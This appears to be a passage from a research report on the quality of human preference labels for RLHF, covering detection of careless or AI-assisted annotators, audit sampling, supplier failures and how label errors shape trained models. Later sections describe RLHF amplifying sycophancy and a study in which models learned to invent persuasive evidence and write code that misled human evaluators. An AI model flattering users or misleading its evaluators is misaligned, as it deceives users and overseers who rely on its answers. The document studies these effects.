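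Timing records can expose someone who compares two long replies in five seconds. They miss anyone who clicks at random and then waits to submit, and they also produce false alarms. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a study of how people reason about moral and factual questions, kept several records that automated checks had flagged. One participant had finished unusually fast and another had scored low on a test for bots, but both had written coherent answers. Two pairs of participants shared internet addresses, but each person's answers were distinct. The study also kept eight people who had failed an attention check, because they had all written substantive answers. These cases are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but they are a good reason to read the work before removing anyone.

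Time targets can also cause the haste that timing checks are meant to catch. In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the US data workers given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer. The Chinese draft guideline similarly allows remote work on less confidential projects if annotators use a virtual desktop with software that audits their behaviour, and it calls for platforms to monitor each account's speed and working hours. Such software might reveal that an annotator pasted a reply from another window. But it cannot detect a chatbot used on a phone, and a record of scrolling and clicking doesn't show whether the annotator thought about the answer.

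### Detecting AI-written answers

Human reviewers often have to decide whether a colleague used AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents from projects in which contractors improve OpenAI's models. One document bans reviewers from using detection software such as GPTZero because "they are not reliable". Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue.

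This is better than trusting a detector's score, but nobody seems to know how often the reviewers are right. One contractor told Cox that people post examples on a messaging channel, ask "Is this AI?" and are usually told yes. The people answering don't know who wrote the text either, so reviewers can grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

False accusations can be common even when a check is fairly good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators use AI, and reviewers flag 80% of them along with 5% of the other 900. That makes 80 correct accusations and 45 false ones, so 36% of the accused are innocent. If only 20 annotators used AI, reviewers with the same error rates would flag 16 of them and 49 innocent people.

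### Comparing labels with a model's choices

A developer can also have an AI judge repeat every comparison and then inspect the labels that differ from the judge's. This is an inexpensive way to find slips, such as a vote for a response that recommends using bleach on wool. However, an annotator who secretly uses a similar model will agree with the judge almost every time, while an expert who notices an error that the judge missed will look unreliable.

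The developer therefore needs to inspect some of the matching labels too. Suppose an AI judge disagrees with 2,000 of 10,000 labels, and experts find that 600 of those 2,000 are wrong. They also check a random 400 of the other 8,000 and find 20 errors, or 5%, which implies about 400 errors among all 8,000. The overall error rate is therefore about 10%, rather than the 6% the developer would have estimated by inspecting only the mismatches.

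### Accepting or rejecting a batch

China's labelling standard makes a supplier discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety labels fail. Suppose a buyer applies the same limit to a random sample of 100 labels, so that a batch passes with five or fewer failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures is

C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels from 100. For p = 0.08, adding up the chances for zero to five failures gives 0.18. A batch that is well over the limit would pass almost one time in five.

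| True failure rate | Passes: sample of 100, all failures noticed | Passes: sample of 400, all failures noticed | Passes: sample of 100, 60% of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 4% | 79% | 87% | 97% |
| 8% | 18% | 1% | 65% |
| 12% | 2% | Under 1% | 27% |

A small sample is also unfair to suppliers, since it would void 21% of batches with an acceptable failure rate of 4%. Checking 400 labels reduces both kinds of mistake. A buyer who wants stronger proof can allow only 12 failures in those 400. A batch with a 5% failure rate would then pass less than 4% of the time, while one with a 2% rate would still pass about 94%.

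A larger sample does not help if reviewers miss bad labels. If they notice only 60% of them, a failure rate of 8% looks like 0.6 × 8% = 4.8%. In a batch of 10,000 labels with 800 bad ones, reviewers who checked every label would find about 480 bad ones, and the batch would pass because the limit is 500.

A buyer can correct for the errors reviewers miss by planting known errors. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100 planted errors, the buyer can divide the observed 4.8% by 0.6 to recover the true 8%. The 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the true failure rate is probably between 7% and 9.5%, all of which is over the limit. The calculation assumes that reviewers never reject good labels and that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If the planted errors are easier to notice, the correction will be too small.

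A batch can also pass while one annotator's labels are worthless. If 20 people each contribute 500 labels and one of them clicks at random, about half of that person's labels will be wrong, but this adds only 2.5 percentage points to the batch's failure rate. The buyer should draw part of the sample evenly from all annotators to calculate a failure rate for each, and draw the rest at random from the whole batch to decide whether to accept it.

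An audit requires the buyer to define a failure. For a safety label, a failure might be marking a reply as harmless when it contains a dangerous instruction. For a preference label, counting a failure only when two experts, judging separately, both consider the choice indefensible under the guidelines is more workable than counting any disagreement with one reviewer, because even an excellent batch would fail that test.

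### Supplier failures in 2025 and 2026

The best-known reports concern Scale AI's work for Google. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore describes an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents about a programme called Bulba Experts. According to those documents, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and AI-generated reasoning.

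Several of the supplier's checks seem to have failed at the same time. A former queue manager said nobody verified the degrees that clients required, and recalled that the company once assigned 800 spammers to a single team. Some contributors who were caught came back by disguising their location, and former contractors said many were paid for nonsense. Supervisors were told to use the detector ZeroGPT, the kind of tool that the OpenAI project's document now rejects. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, also describes mass hiring without proper vetting, but it cites the leaked documents and so is not independent confirmation.

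Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards caught and removed spam before any work reached clients. Both accounts could be partly true. The documents and interviews are good evidence that spam entered the programme, but they do not show how much reached Google. A blind check of random samples from the delivered batches would measure that.

In the clearest case from 2026, two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for using AI, and one admitted using it. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. It did not tell Cox how many people it had removed or what happened to their earlier labels. Removing someone protects only future data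 unless the company also reviews the labels they have already delivered.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. Gold questions should catch this easily if the contractor cannot recognise them. Someone who chooses at random half the time and picks the worse response the other half would answer only 25% of clear-cut gold questions correctly, compared with 50% for someone who always chooses at random. This is one anonymous person's claim, so it shows that sabotage is possible but not that it is common.

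Suppliers can also fail as businesses. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama, the firm with the uneven Fairwork scores, told its creditors in a letter that it was winding down and selling its assets. A client that left all its records with Sama may now struggle to find out who made a label or under which guidelines, though the liquidation is not evidence that the labels were bad.

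### How checks can harm the work

Strict checks remove good annotators along with bad ones. Suppose a careful person has a 2% chance of failing each of five attention checks. Removing anyone who fails one check would exclude about 10% of careful people, while requiring two failures would exclude 0.4%. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) acknowledges that its checks may have been too sensitive. Counting only people who failed more than one check as inattentive would have reduced the inattentive share to 4.6%, or 26 out of 564.

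Real suppliers make such mistakes too. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises a Business Insider investigation of documents that Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link. Some spreadsheets listed thousands of contractors' personal email addresses, with ratings such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". Others named people who had been "mistakenly banned". Outsiders could edit some of the files, so a rating might have changed even if the person's work had not, although Ticong does not report that this happened. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly.

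Memos in the Bulba programme called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This would have excluded honest contributors, and it could have changed which views the remaining labels represented on questions where views differ by region.

Secrecy makes wrongful removals harder to correct. The document for OpenAI's reviewers instructs them not to tell annotators why they suspect AI use, because the explanation would help people hide it. That risk is real, but an honest annotator cannot answer an accusation without knowing the reasons for it. The EU Platform Work Directive's rule on written reasons should help once national law applies it.

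A fair compromise is to let accused annotators explain a sample of their choices to someone who has not seen the accusation, and to have another person relabel the same items blind. This way, the supplier would not have to reveal its detection methods. It should also publish how often appeals succeed, because a check whose findings are overturned in a third of appeals probably needs replacing.

Checks can also change how the annotators who stay label. An annotator whose access depends on a reviewer's approval has a reason to choose what the reviewer would choose, and may learn after a few corrections that the reviewer likes bullet points or dislikes jokes. Approval rates will then rise even if the labels become a worse record of the annotator's own judgement. As with bonuses that reward agreement, the reasoning is the same and the evidence is indirect. A supplier could test for this effect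 by telling annotators that one randomly chosen block of work will not be scored, then comparing their choices in that block with their usual ones.

### What outsiders can find out

The broadest public comparison of developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the drop may be because the researchers made several indicators harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, project website, 2025).

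Three indicators cover disclosure of the five largest sources of new human-generated data, the instructions the developer gave, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about, though their headline results do not single out data labour. In the 2023 edition, every company was opaque about data labour. Some of the improvement in 2024 came from companies clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but does not show what working conditions are like elsewhere.

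Developers could earn all three points without revealing anything about label quality, because the indicators do not cover how often annotators agreed, how many labels failed an audit or how many people the supplier removed. The index also measures what companies disclose, and a clear disclosure can still be inaccurate.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights, so the data's source matters more than the quality of its labels. A summary can list annotation as a type of data without including any information that helps readers judge it, as Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 does with preference data.

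Independent labour audits like Fairwork's examine pay, contracts and management more closely, and their interviews with workers could uncover wrongful bans that are not apparent from a supplier's own records. But these audits don't test the labels, and buyers' quality checks usually don't cover how suppliers treat people. The yearly internal audit in the Chinese draft guideline focuses instead on who owns the data, whether users consented and whether the authorities approved any transfer abroad.

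An auditor could combine the two approaches by drawing a random sample of labels, having experts judge them blind, and interviewing the people who made them about their pay, hours and instructions. This would provide evidence about both label quality and working conditions for the same annotators. It would not prove that bad conditions caused bad labels, since annotators on different contracts may also do different tasks.

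### An audit file

An auditor can only do this if the supplier records the right things when the annotator makes the label. The Chinese draft guideline has a good model for corrections: the log must show who made the original label, who changed it, what each version was and when each person did it. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) adds a checklist for gold questions, which covers how the researchers chose them, how often they appeared and what score led to exclusion. A file for preference and safety labels could combine these with a few other records:

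| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Guideline version | Which labels a faulty rule affected |
| Anonymous annotator code | Whether errors come from a few people |
| Start and finish times | Whether errors increase late in a shift or before a deadline |
| Pay basis, including quotas and bonuses | Whether labels differ between payment schemes |
| Original label, corrected label, and both people's codes and times | Whether reviewers find errors or approve nearly everything |
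| Gold questions, planted errors and their results | How many bad labels the checks probably missed |
| Excluded labels and annotators, with reasons and appeals | Whether a filter removed spam or minority opinions |

The pay basis is easy to record, and researchers could use it to begin comparing labels made under piece rates and hourly pay. Without random assignment, the comparison would be only suggestive.

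The file should contain codes instead of names, and the supplier should store the list linking codes to names separately, with restricted access. Scale AI's open spreadsheets show the risk of not taking these precautions. The buyer should hold its own copy of the coded file in case the supplier closes. The sample contract in the Chinese draft proposes keeping activity logs for two years, but this may be too short for labels that developers keep reusing, as NVIDIA has done with HelpSteer3-Preference.

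Suppose a supplier removes annotator 017 in May for using a chatbot. With this file, the buyer can find all 500 of that person's labels, see which items have no other label, and have experts relabel 100 of the 500 blind. If the labels are poor, the buyer can drop or replace them before the next training run. If they are sound, the supplier should review its decision to remove the annotator.

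## How labelling errors reach the trained model

Any labelling errors that an audit misses go into training. The damage depends more on whether those errors cancel out than on how many there are.

### How a small lean grows

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed that strained annotators favour consoling replies, give a worked example of how a bias could grow during training. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real project.

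Suppose two replies are equally good, so annotators normally choose reply A half the time. One label in five comes from annotators whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. The overall share choosing A is then

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53

A reward model that fits this share exactly, using the Bradley-Terry formula, scores A above B by

ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12

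Finally, the language model is trained to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. If the strength of the penalty is λ, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.12/λ). When λ is 1, a model that used to produce the two replies equally often now produces A 53% of the time, the same rate at which the annotators chose it. Reducing λ to 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and raises A's share to 77%, so a weak penalty amplifies the annotators' slight preference.

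Training amplifies well-founded preferences in the same way, so a bias matters most when annotators would otherwise be almost evenly split between two replies. A bias that moves three percentage points of their choices from B to A leaves B well ahead if the split would have been 60 to 40 in B's favour, but puts A ahead if it would have been 52 to 48.

These figures are based on the assumption of a perfect fit and perfect training. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, and a consoling style that wins on one prompt may lose on another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that only measurement can show how large the effect is.

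### Why 1,000 annotators can count as 48

A large workforce does not necessarily provide many independent opinions. Annotators at one supplier share training, schedules and supervisors, so their choices may resemble one another. Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers. If N annotators each provide one label and work in clusters of n people, they are worth

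N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent annotators. With 1,000 people in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48. The margin of error around an even split grows from 3 points to 14.

Doubling the staff in the same five clusters would raise the effective number only from 48 to 49. Spreading the original 1,000 people over 25 clusters of 40 would raise it to 204. The correlation of 0.1 is also illustrative, because nobody has measured it among preference annotators.

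This loss of precision is separate from the bias. In the example, the bias averages three points whether the annotators count as 1,000 or as 48. The correlation only makes the bias harder to detect, because it is much smaller than the 14-point margin of error. Using more suppliers would narrow the margin, but the bias will remain if they all impose the same rushed quota.

### When random errors are tolerable

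Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. If a share p of annotators would choose A, and a share ε of all labels then flip at random, the recorded share is

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If A is truly preferred to B in 80% of comparisons and 20% of labels are flipped at random, the recorded share preferring A is 68%. A's fitted lead over B falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still leads. On average, random flips do not change the order if they affect fewer than half the labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports that a reward that preserves the true order is enough to improve the model.

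The cost is that the developer needs more labels. Flips shrink the gap between the recorded share and 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so for a close comparison the same certainty takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels:

| Labels flipped at random | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

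A careless label can still be right by chance. If careless annotators choose by coin toss, as Liu and colleagues assume, half of their labels are correct, so a dataset with 40% careless labels has only 20% wrong labels.

Two papers from 2024 also found that labelling errors do mild harm at low rates and much more at high rates. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's choices as correct, added errors, and trained a much smaller language model on the result. They measured its win rate, which is how often its answers beat those it gave before this training. Below 30% errors, each extra 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped slightly at 45%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*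 (2024) found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped.

Newer studies mostly confirm this tolerance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on the benchmark RewardBench. With a quarter of the labels random, the score was 0.804, close to the score with none. It fell to 0.757 with half random and to 0.532, near chance, with all random. Scores on safety questions fell least, which fits the finding that BeaverTails annotators agreed more on safety than on helpfulness.

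In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove that if the examples fall into clearly separate groups, a model can keep its error rate near zero with any share of labels flipped, up to a limit just below 50%. The gap between that limit and 50% shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million cuts it about eightfold. When the groups are less distinct, the model needs far more data. The proof assumes that each answer is a single token (a word or part of one), which makes the task much simpler than choosing between two long replies.

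Random error is therefore tolerable when most comparisons are clear, labels are plentiful, and mistakes are unrelated to the characteristics of the replies. Real preference data often fail the first condition. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset are wrong, and notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% for the same data. Both figures probably include some honest differences of opinion.

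The tolerance may not extend to other kinds of training either. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examined training where the reward comes from checking an answer instead of from preferences. It found no safe level of error, with measurable losses at error rates of 20% to 30%.

### What accuracy tests miss

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy, which is how often it picks the response that people preferred. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, shows that accuracy can reveal little about the effect of labelling errors. Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two sizes of reward model on each version. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but its choice changed on 11% of test pairs. Retraining alone might have changed some of those choices.

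Reversing 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses. Wu treats this as hidden damage, but a good model should show some of this narrowing, because less certain labels justify smaller gaps. The model can also still rank the responses in the same order.

Wu also used the smaller models to choose the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. A model trained with half its labels reversed chose no better than chance, as measured by the scores of the model trained on the original labels. Its own scores for the chosen replies still rose as the number of candidates grew. A rising reward score is not evidence that the labels were sound, because the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first eight.

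The effect of labelling errors depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the strongest preferences left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30% with the weakest preferences nearly destroyed it. Hurried annotators plausibly make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, so their errors may be the more harmful kind.

Two other studies seem to contradict Wu. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) improved a reward model by reversing the 20% of labels with the weakest preferences. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 20% to 25% of the labels in two human datasets, choosing those that a model scored as wrong, and the language models trained on the new labels improved more. These two methods probably corrected mainly mistaken labels, while Wu reversed many correct labels on close comparisons.

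Methods designed for random labelling errors can also fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to response length, creating a false preference for short responses. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, an existing method for handling noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. In the simulations of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), errors tied to an irrelevant feature did no more harm than random errors when the features followed a bell curve, but they did more harm when the distribution was skewed. None of the methods tested in that paper could undo flipped labels on close comparisons.

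People often fail to notice when their own label has been reversed. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between pairs of responses. On four of each person's 20 comparisons, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to object 91% of the time. One participant had preferred an explanation linking the name Lucifer to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the swapped response, which called Lucifer a planet. Some people may have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. A supplier that asks annotators to confirm old choices should therefore show them both responses again, without marking the one they chose.

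### Agreement and length

Even careful annotators can share tastes that form a pattern in their labels. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises their work as showing that training against models of these preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. This shows how visible the problem can become, but not that paid annotators caused it.

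Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate that light training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief when replies that agree with the user score higher on average than replies that correct them. The size of the increase also depends on how often the starting model agrees. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 0.12 higher and the penalty strength is 0.1, as before. A model that endorsed the false belief 10% of the time would then do so 27% of the time, but one that started at 0.1% would rise only to 0.3%.

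Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores back to comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. For each comparison, they take the logarithm of the odds that people choose agreement, then average the results. A majority of slight leans towards agreement does not settle the matter. If people choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time on nine comparisons and 5% of the time on a tenth, the average is

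(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 = −0.11

The fitted rewards then favour correction, because one firm rejection outweighs nine mild preferences.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers chose the best-scoring reply from a larger set, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. This confirms that a biased reward changes a model's behaviour, but does not show which annotators, if any, caused the bias.

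One conjecture is that when a supplier has the same person write a prompt and judge the replies, that person may reward a reply for sharing their own mistake. Giving the judging to someone else should weaken this effect, but nobody has yet tested this.

The evidence on length is harder to interpret. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between response length and score was 0.16 with the original labels, perhaps because longer answers are sometimes better, and it rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed. When half the labels were reversed, they contained no information about length, yet the model favoured longer responses more strongly than before. Part of this preference must therefore come from the network or its training, not from the annotators.

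### Wrong answers that persuade people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They then tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers to decide which answer was right. The readers had three minutes and could consult the story. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

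The reading task used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from the Chatbot Arena website and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming task rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong decisions by evaluators | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
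| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading and slightly more time than before on programs, so they had not reduced their effort. Models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often.

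The evaluators who tested the finished models had little time, and their time limits were the same before and after RLHF. The judgements used to train the task-specific reward model came from people with no time limit. The experiment therefore does not show that time pressure makes training labels worse.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Wen told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either, and the critics responded that those judges had other help.

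A repeat of the training used the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. That pattern also disappeared with the newer model and the shortened stories, though accuracy stayed near chance. The repeat did not include the human evaluation, the task-specific version or the programming experiment, in which the software had cut about a third of the prompts short.

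The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the reading results are now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They are better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its judge can check the facts. An annotator with no time to open a source is in a similar position, so a similar result is plausible. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people, and note that this has happened in released products that learned from users' feedback.

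### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied annotators' pay, hours or exposure to distressing material, collected preference labels under each condition, and trained a model on each set. Several studies have run similar experiments.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five screen layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets, then trained classifiers on the labels from each layout. Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when all the options were on one screen, and 33.5% when they judged every tweet for hate speech first, then went through them all again for offensive language. Classifiers trained on labels from different layouts also made different predictions. Kern and colleagues suspect that tiredness lowered the quality of the second pass. All the annotators were paid a fixed hourly wage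 and the task was tweet classification, so the results may not apply to other pay arrangements or to RLHF.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) varied the information people saw, their training and the wording of the question. These changes affected people's preferences and the rewards an algorithm learned from them, but the participants were comparing vehicle routes in a simple game, not chatbot replies. Ali and colleagues trained language models on different versions of human ratings and found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings. They made the simpler versions by merging categories in the same ratings, so the annotators' task never changed.

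A direct experiment could compare piece rates with hourly pay. Researchers would randomly assign 200 annotators from one pool to the two payment schemes. They would set the piece rate so that both groups earn about the same per hour, to avoid also testing the amount of pay. Each group would work in ten separate teams of ten. Every team would label the same 5,000 comparisons, 500 per person, under the same guidelines. At the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, the 100,000 labels would cost $130,000.

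The researchers would then train one reward model on each team's labels, with identical settings, and test all 20 on new comparisons that experts had judged without a time limit. They should add pairs of replies that differ only in length, confidence or agreement with a user's mistake, since average accuracy could hide a lean. If the accuracy of models from the same payment scheme has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error for the difference between the schemes is

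2.1 × 1.5 × √(2/10) = 1.4 points

Treating the 100,000 labels as independent would give a much smaller margin and a false sense of certainty.

The researchers could also separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. They could reverse some of the hourly workers' labels at random until these had as many errors as the piece-rate labels, then train the reward models again. If the piece-rate models still did worse, the pattern of errors would be the cause. Finally, they would train a language model with rewards from each scheme and have experts compare the models' answers without knowing which scheme each came from.

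The analysis should also report which annotators quit. If a piece rate makes careful annotators quit, losing them is part of its effect on the model, and replacing them without recording that they left would hide that effect.

The same design could test breaks or quotas. To test the effects of distressing material, researchers could recruit annotators who already do both safety and preference work, and randomly assign which they do first each day. They could then train one model on the preference labels made before safety work and another on those made after it. Comparing the models would show whether the effects carry over into the next task, without exposing anyone to more distressing material.
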